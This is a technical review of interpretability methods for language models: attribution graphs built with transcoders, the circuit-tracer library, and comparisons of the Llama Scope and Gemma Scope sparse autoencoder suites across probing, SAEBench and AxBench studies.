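Goodfire could steer Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE at a single layer, but tracing how a model arrived at an answer involves all the layers. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs for this in 2025. Each graph shows which latents and input tokens contributed to later latents and to the output for a single prompt. Building a graph requires a transcoder for every MLP in the model. Google had published a full set for Gemma 2 2B, and OpenMOSS had published one for Llama 3.1 8B, but the public tool Anthropic released in May 2025 included only Google's transcoders.

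### How to build an attribution graph

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the method that anyone can run. The tool runs the prompt through the language model and records every MLP's input and output. It then gives each input to that layer's transcoder, which produces a list of active latents and a prediction of the MLP's output.

Transcoders never predict MLP outputs perfectly. If they replaced the MLPs outright, their errors would build up from layer to layer and could change the model's answer. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the usual alternative, a "local replacement model", which adds each transcoder's error back so that every MLP output stays exactly the same. The graph shows these errors as separate nodes, which have known effects on later latents but no known interpretation.

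Two other parts of the model still make it hard to say how much one latent affects another. Attention decides how much information to copy from each earlier token, and normalisation rescales the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer reads it. Both depend on the input. The tool therefore holds the attention patterns and scaling factors at the values they had on this prompt. With these fixed, everything between one latent and a later one is linear, and the direct effect of latent $s$ on latent $t$ is

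$$a_{s \to t} = z_s\,\big(e_t \cdot J\,d_s\big)$$

Here $z_s$ is the earlier latent's activation, $d_s$ is its decoder direction and $e_t$ is the later latent's encoder direction. The matrix $J$ describes how a change in one MLP's output alters the input to a later MLP, on the same token or, through attention, on a later one. If only the residual stream connects the two latents, $J$ is just a rescaling, and the formula is much the same as the simple product from Dunefsky and colleagues.

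Suppose a latent has a raw score of 5 on the last token of a prompt. The graph might attribute 2.5 to latents on an earlier token, 1 to latents on the same token, 0.5 to the input tokens and 1 to error nodes. Apart from constant terms, these contributions add up to the full score. A fifth of the score therefore comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

A single backward pass, the operation used to compute gradients in training, gives the contribution of every earlier node to one target. The tool starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability, and repeats the calculation for the active latents. The resulting graph is too dense to read, so the tool prunes it. By default, it keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the output and the connections that account for 98%. The researcher then reads passages that activate the remaining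 latents, labels each latent and groups those that seem to have the same function.

The graph is only a hypothesis, partly because it holds constant some things that would change in the actual model. To test it, researchers alter the latents in question and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Even a graph that passes this test can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why attention moved it.

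### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Hanna and colleagues' main example is the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Gemma 2 2B answers "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph that they published on Neuronpedia has 19 latents in five labelled groups:

| Label | Token | Layers |
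|---|---|---|
| capital | "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| state | "state" | 0, 6 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| capital cities, or say a capital city | "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |
| preposition followed by place name | "is" | 18, 19 |

The Texas latents fire on "Dallas", even though the word "Texas" isn't in the prompt. Attention carries their effect forward to "is", where the model has to produce the answer. This suggests that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin.

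To check, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found latents for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%. (The chart of these results gives a slightly different prompt, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in".)

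The later layers seem to use the state to find its capital, since "California" wasn't among the five most likely answers. It would have ranked first if the California latents had simply made the model name a state. However, the researchers made two large changes at once, so the test shows that these latents can control the answer, but not how much the Texas latents contribute at their normal strength.

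It is also unclear which transcoders produced the published graph. The text describes a cross-layer set with 2.5 million latents, but the linked graph seems to use Gemma Scope's ordinary transcoders. Every latent number in the graph is below 16,384, the width of Google's transcoders, and one of them, number 5943 in layer 21, also appears as a Gemma Scope latent in Lin's (2025) post *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*. Getting the same explanation from both sets of transcoders would be good evidence for it, but Hanna and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

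Hanna and colleagues' second example definitely uses Gemma Scope. Given "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), Gemma continues in Spanish with "baloncesto en la NBA". The graph has separate latents for basketball and for Spanish. When the researchers multiplied the Spanish latents by −2, the model switched to English but kept the sport, writing "basket for the Boston Celtics", although Jordan never played for the Celtics.

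### The circuit-tracer library

Anthropic announced the circuit-tracer library in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* on 29 May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as fellows in an Anthropic research programme, and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built the web version. The first demonstrations covered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller and newer than Llama 3.1 8B.

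To support Gemma in the library, Hanna and Piotrowski could use transcoders that Google had already trained, but for Llama they trained their own. The documentation for version 0.5.0 on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page shows that the list of ready-made sets has since grown. That version was uploaded from a copy of the project rather than its main repository, so the list may differ slightly from the official one.

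| Language model | Ordinary transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Google's, from Gemma Scope | two sets, by Hanna and Piotrowski |
| Llama 3.2 1B | one set, by Hanna and Piotrowski | one set, by Hanna and Piotrowski |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and instruction-tuned | yes | none |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | yes | none |
| GPT-OSS 20B | none | one set |

Llama Scope's transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B are missing from both this list and the one Hanna and colleagues gave in November 2025, so the library apparently never offered them as a ready-made set. A user could add them by converting the files, writing a configuration file and collecting passages that activate each latent, but this takes much more work than loading the Gemma transcoders, which only requires the name "gemma".

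Hanna and colleagues don't give a reason for the omission, but it probably isn't size. Llama Scope's smaller transcoders hold about 8.6 billion weights across all 32 layers, and the library supports Qwen3 14B, whose transcoders hold many more.

Gemma 2 2B was also easier to use because its transcoders needed less memory. It was the only model that Hanna and colleagues could offer on the free version of Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's computers, because the free version had limited memory. Llama 3.2 1B is a smaller model, but its ordinary transcoders have 131,072 latents per layer, while Gemma Scope's have 16,384. At two bytes per weight, the Llama set takes up about 17 gigabytes and the Gemma set about 4. The free Colab machines had 12.7 gigabytes of ordinary memory and 15 on the graphics card, so the full Llama set would not fit in either.

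Neuronpedia added to Gemma's advantage over Llama. In June 2025, its website could generate graphs on demand only for Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope's transcoders. Users could type a prompt and get a graph in a few seconds, without code or a graphics card. Lin counted almost 5,000 graphs in roughly the first two weeks. Llama users could upload graphs they had made elsewhere, but by November Neuronpedia had added on-demand graphs for only one other model, Qwen3 4B.

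The Gemma latents also had better labels. Many latents in late layers matter because of the word they make the model output next, and descriptions based only on their inputs can miss this. Neuronpedia's older method described latent 5943, from the Dallas graph, as a mix of locations, political words and code. Lin's new method also uses the words that a latent makes more likely, and it labeled the same latent "cities". It labeled another latent "say 8" because the next token was always the number 8. Neuronpedia ran the method on layers 16 to 25 of Gemma Scope's transcoders, where such latents are most likely to matter.

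### Skip transcoders and Llama 3.2 1B

The ordinary transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B are skip transcoders, a design that EleutherAI proposed in January 2025. On a single token, an MLP behaves roughly like a matrix for small changes in its input, and it can respond to changes in many directions. A transcoder with 32 active latents can respond to changes in at most 32 directions, because the inactive latents pass nothing on. This is a severe limit, since Llama 3.2 1B's activations have 2,048 dimensions.

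The skip connection eases this limit by adding one linear term:

$$\text{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ can respond to changes in every direction, but it is the same for every token, so the latents still have to represent the part of the computation that varies between tokens. The drawback is that part of the layer's computation bypasses the latents. A graph can still account for this part because the path is linear, but the path has no latents to label.

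EleutherAI also used the study to compare transcoders with SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the two about equally interpretable in a small human test. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that in EleutherAI's study, transcoder latents scored higher than SAE latents on automated tests. Shabalin had also worked on that study. Such scores can't show whether a latent performs the same computation as the original MLP.

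The choice of activation rule matters when using the Llama 3.2 1B transcoders. Hanna and colleagues list them as ReLU transcoders, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found that they behave like TopK transcoders with about 32 active latents per token. They left 15% of the variance unexplained with TopK and 99% with ReLU, which makes them useless with ReLU. Piotrowski worked on both papers, so the newer TopK description is probably a correction.

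A January 2026 release of the circuit-tracer library fixed a bug that had made error nodes too large in Llama 3.2 1B graphs built with skip transcoders. Older graphs of this model may therefore look less complete than they should, and comparing them with Gemma graphs from the same period could be unfair to Llama.

In a later comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a median replacement score of 0.66 for both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. This score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the input tokens through latents rather than from error nodes, so about a third of the influence in a typical graph is unexplained for either model. They measured it on up to 200 short prompts per model, using transcoders that Hanna and Piotrowski had trained. Larger models had lower medians, 0.49 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.40 for Qwen3 14B.

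### Cross-layer transcoders

Attribution graphs often contain the same concept many times, as with the six Texas latents in the Dallas graph. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace such a series with one latent, because it adds up contributions from all the layers so far:

$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}\,z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

Here $z_\ell$ holds the latents that read from layer $\ell$, and $\hat{m}_{\ell'}$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell'$. The graphs are smaller, but the transcoders are very large. Hanna and Piotrowski's wider CLT for Gemma 2 2B has about 98,000 latents per layer, according to *Circuit Tracer Transcoders* on Neuronpedia. That comes to roughly 85 billion weights, more than 30 times as many as the language model, so the library leaves most of them on disk until they are needed.

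Training a CLT has become easier. In March 2026, Draye, Palit and colleagues released *CLT-Forge*, a library that trains CLTs, labels their latents and passes them to circuit-tracer. They used it to train a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 latents per layer, on 300 million tokens of public web text. Training took 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 graphics cards, which many university groups could rent. Storing the activations as 8-bit numbers and compressing them cut the disk space from about 20 terabytes to about 4, though the rounding introduced an error of 12.5%.

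Draye and colleagues believe theirs is the first open-source code to train CLTs on a model of this size. That seems doubtful, because Neuronpedia had already announced CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B in August 2025, along with an open training library from EleutherAI. The newer library's advantage is that it combines steps that previously needed several tools.

Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 across GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, and say their CLTs explain 70% to 80% of the variance. These scores are higher than the 0.66 that Shabalin and Piotrowski found, but the two studies used different prompts and numbers of active latents, so the difference doesn't establish that Draye and colleagues' CLTs are better.

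A smaller graph can also be less accurate. Suppose layer 5 of the model detects Dallas, layer 9 uses this to produce Texas, and layer 14 uses Texas to produce Austin. A CLT could learn a latent that reads "Dallas" at layer 5 and writes "Austin" directly at layer 14. The CLT would predict the MLP outputs well, but the graph would leave out the step through Texas.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found preliminary evidence of this kind of problem in the public CLTs for both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in the layer where it began, with correlations ranging from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections don't match what the model does. That is plausible, but a latent could also represent a real combination of neurons. They haven't tested the connections by intervention.

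### Latents that are close to single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski spend most of their paper on whether circuit tracing needs transcoders at all. Researchers started training SAEs and transcoders because individual neurons respond to many unrelated things, but many transcoder latents are close copies of individual neurons.

In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, each neuron computes two scores from the input $x$ and multiplies them, after passing one through a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

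$$a_i = \sigma\big(w_{\text{gate}}^{(i)} \cdot x\big)\,\big(w_{\text{up}}^{(i)} \cdot x\big)$$

The result can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and different inputs produce each case. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one with the input direction $w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}}$ and one with $w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}}$. They call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both closely align with those of one such unit, using a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test.

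They examined 13 public transcoder sets. The table gives some of their results and those for the skip transcoders, all taken about two-thirds of the way through each model with a cutoff of 0.6.

| Transcoders | Latents per layer | Latents that match a neuron | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 32K | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 131K | 16.2% | 59.2% |
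| Skip transcoders, Llama 3.2 1B | 131K | 11.7% | 54.8% |
| CLT, Llama 3.2 1B | 32K | 13.0% | 38.0% |
| CLT, Gemma 2 2B | 16K | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 4B | 262K | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 27B | 262K | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are often a small part of the dictionary, but they fire so frequently that they make up around half of the active features on a typical token. The share depends on the cutoff and the layers. With a cutoff of 0.7, averaged over the second half of the model, it falls to 34% for Llama Scope's narrower transcoders, 25% for the Llama 3.2 1B CLT and 35% for the Gemma 2 2B CLT. The study didn't include the original Gemma Scope transcoders, so it can't show whether they copy neurons more or less than Llama Scope's do.

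Neuron features also seem to account for most of the transcoder's ability to imitate the MLP. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder and about the same for its neuron features alone. The remaining latents reached only about 0.05. They might represent something real, but they don't respond to small changes the way the MLP does.

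The evidence from repeated training is more mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with different random seeds and found that most latents shared between two TopK transcoders were neuron features. They say that only neuron features have a stable counterpart in the MLP. But with JumpReLU, about 67,000 of 262,000 latents reappeared in the second run and only about 13,000 latents were neuron features, so many stable latents weren't copies of neurons. The difference matters here because Google trained its transcoders with JumpReLU and OpenMOSS trained Llama Scope's with TopK. These runs covered one layer of one Gemma model, with fewer than 500 million training tokens each, so Llama Scope's transcoders may be more stable than the ones in this experiment.

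A case study on Llama 3.1 8B raises a similar doubt. Earlier research had traced much of the model's addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. In Llama Scope's wider transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents that write to the same part of the output. Removing all of them reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Of these 87 latents, 63 closely match neurons and 24 don't. Removing the 24 alone had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that they are artifacts of incomplete training. However, removing only the 63 left accuracy at 75.2%, far above the 30.6% after removing all 87. If the 24 were irrelevant, those two accuracies should be about the same. I think it's more likely that the 24 can partly take over when the 63 are missing.

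Transcoders are also clearly better at detecting specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. The passage that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0% for neurons. The graphs also contain fewer neuron features in early layers, so neurons seem to be a better substitute for transcoders in late layers than in early ones.

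Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many latents as the MLP has neurons, assuming that is what they mean by "expansion factor". Both families include transcoders below this threshold. Llama Scope's narrower transcoders have 2.3 times as many latents as neurons, and Gemma Scope's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, which most of the early public attribution graphs used, have only 1.8 times as many. Llama Scope's wider transcoders are well above the threshold, at 9.1 times.

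Neurons come with every open model, so a researcher can trace a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B without waiting for anyone to train or convert transcoders. But graphs built from neurons aren't always as complete as those built from transcoders. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope 2's transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, though the TopK transcoders in the same test did not. There is therefore still good reason to use Google's transcoders on Gemma 3, but neurons are the better starting point on Llama.

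## How the quality of the suites compares

OpenMOSS and DeepMind both published quality scores for their SAEs, but comparing those scores doesn't show which suite is better. The two groups used different language models, text and sparsity levels, and they defined their main measure of reconstruction differently. Other researchers have since run tests, but these mostly compare SAEs with simpler methods, and few include Llama.

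### Why the published scores don't line up

He and colleagues report explained variance for Llama Scope, which they define as

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}$$

This metric divides the reconstruction error by the activation's full squared length. The FVU that Lieberum and colleagues report for Gemma Scope instead divides it by the variation around the mean activation, which can be much smaller.

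Suppose the activations at some site have an average squared length of 100. The mean activation accounts for 80 of this, and the remaining 20 is variation from token to token. An SAE with an average squared error of 5 explains 95% by Llama Scope's measure. Its FVU is 5/20, or 0.25, so it explains 75% by Gemma Scope's. An SAE that always produced the mean would score 80% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

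If the mean accounts for a share $m$ of the average squared length, then, apart from details of averaging,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{1-\text{EV}}{1-m}$$

Anyone with access to the activations can measure $m$ and convert one score into the other. But $m$ can differ between layers and models, so no single correction works for a whole suite.

Delta LM loss has the same definition in both papers, but it depends on the language model. Llama and Gemma cut text into tokens differently, so a rise of 0.1 per token doesn't mean the same thing for both. The papers also used different test text: Llama Scope used 50 million tokens of held-out SlimPajama, while Gemma Scope used about 2 million tokens from the same private distribution as Gemma 1's training text. Each suite therefore had the advantage of being tested on the kind of text it was trained on.

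The interpretability scores are even harder to compare. For Llama Scope, GPT-4o read the 20 passages that most strongly activated a latent and rated the pattern from 1 (none) to 5 (clear, with no exceptions). A latent could therefore get a 5 even if its weaker activations followed no clear pattern. DeepMind used different tests for Gemma Scope, either asking people whether a latent was interpretable (yes, maybe or no) or having Gemini Flash predict its activations. Gemma Scope's results therefore include no figure comparable to the finding that about 10% of Llama Scope's latents are uninterpretable.

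### A probing test with SAEs from both suites

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAEs from both suites on probing, which means training a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to detect some property of the text. The 113 yes-or-no datasets cover questions such as whether a headline made the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether an athlete plays basketball.

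An ordinary probe uses all the numbers in the activation. For an SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128, and trained a classifier on those alone. If latents match real concepts, this should help most when training data is scarce or unreliable, because the classifier has fewer irrelevant patterns to learn.

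They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They then compared two imaginary practitioners. One can choose among five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and the other can also choose SAE probes. Both pick whatever does best on validation data, and the comparison uses their scores on separate test data:

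$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of baselines and SAE probes}) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of baselines})$$

Having SAE probes as an option can lower the test score. If an SAE probe scores 0.92 in validation and 0.88 on the test, while logistic regression scores 0.91 and 0.90, a practitioner who chooses by validation score picks the SAE probe and scores 0.02 lower on the test than with logistic regression. This method avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs, reporting the one with the best test score and concluding that SAEs are better.

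| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 20 | 16 |
| SAEs | Gemma Scope at 16K, 131K and 1M, each with its highest L0 | one Llama Scope SAE, 128K, L0 of 55 |
| Plenty of balanced data | SAE probe chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; average AUC fell slightly | no significant gain; a few datasets favoured the SAE |
| Scarce data, uneven classes or wrong labels | no average gain | no gain |
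| Test text unlike the training text | SAE probes often worse than logistic regression | not tested |

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes with as few as two training examples, with "yes" examples as rare as 5%, and with up to half of the labels randomly flipped. For the flipped labels, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, since the validation data would also be unreliable. SAE probes still gave no advantage on average on Gemma, and the Llama results led to the same conclusion.

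The Gemma tests also show one way SAE probes fail. A Gemma Scope latent for "living room" detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't fire on the French phrase. Someone who trusted its label, "mentions of living rooms", would have expected it to work in both languages. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't repeat this test on Llama, so it isn't known whether Llama Scope's latents are as limited to English.

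This study does not establish which suite is better. Kantamneni and colleagues found that Gemma Scope SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, so they used the highest L0 available, while the Llama Scope SAE had an L0 of 55. They also had three Gemma Scope widths to choose from and only one for Llama Scope. They chart the Llama results as the gap between SAE probes and Llama's own baselines, which shows whether the SAE helps on Llama but not whether it is better than Google's SAEs.

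### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench tests SAEs on more than one kind of task. Karvonen and colleagues include the usual measure of reconstruction, automated interpretation, probing, feature absorption and the Tokyo-to-Paris editing test. The other three tests remove something and check what else changes:

- In the unlearning test, they force latents linked to dangerous biology to negative values whenever they fire. A good SAE makes the model worse at questions about that subject and leaves its other knowledge alone.
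- In spurious correlation removal, they start with a classifier that has learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. They set a few gender latents to zero and measure how far the classifier recovers.
- In targeted probe perturbation, they train a probe for each of several classes and remove the latents most relevant to one class. Ideally, only that class's probe gets worse.

Setting latents to zero is a harder test than steering, because removing a concept requires finding every latent that represents it, while increasing the activation of one may be enough to steer.

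Karvonen and colleagues trained their own SAEs on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, and tested Gemma Scope SAEs for the 2B and 9B models. The paper lists no Llama models, so it has no scores for Llama Scope, or for EleutherAI's and Goodfire's SAEs, on absorption or on how cleanly they separate concepts.

Simple baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks, but Karvonen and colleagues kept those tasks so the benchmark would cover a wide range of criteria. On probing, their SAEs did clearly better than a baseline that used individual coordinates of the residual stream. But that is a weak baseline, and the advantage disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues let their baselines use the whole activation.

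No L0 was best at everything. A low L0 often made latents easier for people to interpret, while a high L0 improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. Llama Scope's L0 of about 50 is at the bottom of that range, so it should suit someone reading latents better than someone who needs them to separate concepts cleanly. Gemma Scope users can choose from several L0s.

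When Karvonen and colleagues increased SAE width from 4K to 65K, reconstruction and automated interpretation scores generally improved, but absorption got worse for every design, although only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Neither Llama Scope nor the original Gemma Scope used Matryoshka training. If the trend continues above 65K, the 128K SAEs in Llama Scope and the 1M SAEs in Gemma Scope will be more prone to absorption than the narrower SAEs in the same suites, even though they score better on the usual measures.

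Results on Gemma may not carry over to Llama. Matryoshka SAEs removed spurious correlations better than other SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, but not on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less well, which would make the test less meaningful. Llama 3.1 8B is much more capable than Pythia, so its results would probably look more like Gemma's, but that is a guess.

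### AxBench, and how well SAEs steer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a method can detect a concept in text and whether it can make a model write about that concept. The tests used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with Gemma Scope SAEs at two layers of each. Like SAEBench, AxBench includes no Llama models.

For each layer, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. A language model then wrote 144 short training examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the examples for one concept cost under a cent. The supervised methods were trained on these examples, while the SAE used the latent already labeled with the concept.

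To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions while pushing it towards the concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero. An SAE therefore can't do well by making the model repeat "baseball" over and over. The table gives averages over the four layers, and detection is scored by AUC.

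| Method | What it does | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | asks a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | finetunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Bag of words | counts words, without using Gemma | 0.914 | – |
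| SAE, latent chosen by label | uses the latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen from examples | uses the latent that best separates the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The SAEs did badly at both concept detection and steering. Even difference in means, which takes one subtraction, beat them at steering. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose a latent, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the SAEs usually had a latent that could detect the concept, but the label pointed to the wrong one. The poor detection was mostly due to Neuronpedia's labels, which often describe a particular word when the latent represents something broader.

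Even then, detection was only about as good as counting words. Wu and colleagues note that word counts pick up quirks of text written by a language model, so this part of the benchmark may be too easy to show what SAEs can do.

Detection improved, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A latent that fires reliably on a concept may have little effect on what the model writes next. Goodfire had run into a similar problem in its demo for Llama 3 8B.

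For Gemma 2 2B, Wu and colleagues also had to use SAEs trained on the base model, because Google had released none for the chat version. That may have lowered the scores, but it can't be the main reason they were low, because SAEs steered almost as badly on the 9B model.

### A partial answer to AxBench

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because it relied on poor labels. They labelled Gemma Scope latents with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. A latent gets the label "baseball" if it is active on many of the tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely active in other posts.

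They then removed latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and label. With these, SAEs came close to LoRA on AxBench's steering test but still trailed prompting. This is a large improvement, since LoRA scored about 0.6 on Gemma 2 9B in the original benchmark, three to four times as high as the SAEs. The paper's full title says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, which is true of some baselines but not of prompting, the simplest one.

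The two tests measure different things, though. AxBench starts with a concept and tests a latent for it, even if the SAE has no good one. Jørgensen and Hansen start with all the latents and keep the ones that look most promising. Their result shows that some latents steer well and can be found in advance, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for a given concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, and they describe AxBench as using one strength for all latents. But in the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept. If they did, the improvement probably comes mostly from better labels and from dropping the weaker latents.

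They also found signs that Gemma Scope SAEs can steer at both low and high L0s. This evidence comes from a different model, but it counts against Goodfire's impression that sparser SAEs steer better. An L0 of 50 or 120 is therefore not much reason to reject a Llama SAE for steering.

### DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind's own interpretability team came to a similar view in its research notes of March 2025. Smith and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in user requests, including kinds absent from the detector's training data, such as jailbreaks. This is a good test for SAEs because a latent that represents harmful intent in general should still fire when the wording changes.

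Ordinary linear probes did very well, even on the unfamiliar requests. Probes built from a small number of SAE latents could fit the training data but did clearly worse on the new kinds of request. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even equal performance would have been disappointing, because training a probe takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a suite of SAEs.

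The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, but it kept SAEs as one tool among several and still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. The decision doesn't show that Gemma Scope is worse than Llama Scope, because the notes give no reason to think that Llama SAEs would have done better.

### Are SAEs still useful for exploration?

All of these tests start with a concept someone has already chosen and can label. A probe for harmful intent needs examples of it, but an SAE doesn't, so it might help a researcher notice something they hadn't thought to look for. Smith and colleagues themselves found SAEs fairly helpful for spotting misleading patterns in datasets.

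Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent in a 1M-wide Gemma Scope SAE that fired on ungrammatical sentences but often differed from the labels in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Where the two differed, the latent was often right. For example, CoLA had marked "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25%.

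In another dataset, a latent that fired mostly on full stops separated ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82. The AI text usually ended in a full stop, while the human text more often ended in a space. A detector trained on this dataset might therefore have learned to detect punctuation.

Kantamneni and colleagues then found that they could have detected these problems without an SAE. Logistic regression also picked out the mislabelled sentences, and running the other probe on ordinary text showed that it responded to punctuation. This weakens the case for SAEs but doesn't remove it, because they found both problems with SAEs first, and it is easier to think of the right baseline once the answer is known. An SAE also breaks a dataset's patterns into many separate latents, while a probe gives only one direction.

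SAEs seem to beat the alternatives outright in a few cases. Kantamneni and colleagues mention one where removing SAE latents worked better than baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code) when labelled data was scarce. They warn that each of these successes covers a single example and that some were compared with weak baselines.

For exploration, labels and browsing tools probably matter more than a small difference in reconstruction error. Kantamneni and colleagues cite Neuronpedia's ready-made descriptions as a practical advantage of SAEs. But AxBench shows that these descriptions often point to the wrong latent, so a user of either suite should read the passages that activate a latent before relying on its label.

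### What happens on a random network

Automated interpretation scores may be a poor way to compare suites, even though anyone can run the same test on any SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found that the latents looked interpretable too. Automated scores barely distinguished these latents from those in properly trained models.

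This test uses a properly trained SAE on an untrained language model. DeepMind's earlier check used a trained language model and found that an SAE with random weights scored much worse than trained ones.

This is probably because even a random network's activations depend on which words are in the text. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for "Tuesday" that another language model can easily describe, even though the random network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. A high score shows that a latent's pattern is easy to put into words, but not that the latent represents something the model learned or uses.

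Even if Llama Scope's latents scored 0.80 on an automated test and Gemma Scope's scored 0.75, Llama Scope wouldn't necessarily be more informative about its model. Its SAEs might have more latents for single words. A fair comparison would include a random version of each language model as a control and measure how far each suite scores above its own control.

### Which suite is better?

These studies don't show that either suite has better SAEs. The probing study comes closest to testing both suites the same way, and neither suite beat simple baselines in it.

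Researchers have compared TopK and JumpReLU on the same language model, which gives some indirect evidence about the training recipes. Karvonen and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations better than JumpReLU when L0 was below 100, and that most designs were about equal between 100 and 500. DeepMind had found JumpReLU at least as good as TopK on Gemma 2 9B. Kantamneni and colleagues tried eight SAE designs in their probing test and found no significant improvement from newer ones. The choice between TopK and JumpReLU is therefore unlikely to make one suite much better than the other, although none of these comparisons tested Llama Scope's step of switching to a threshold after training.

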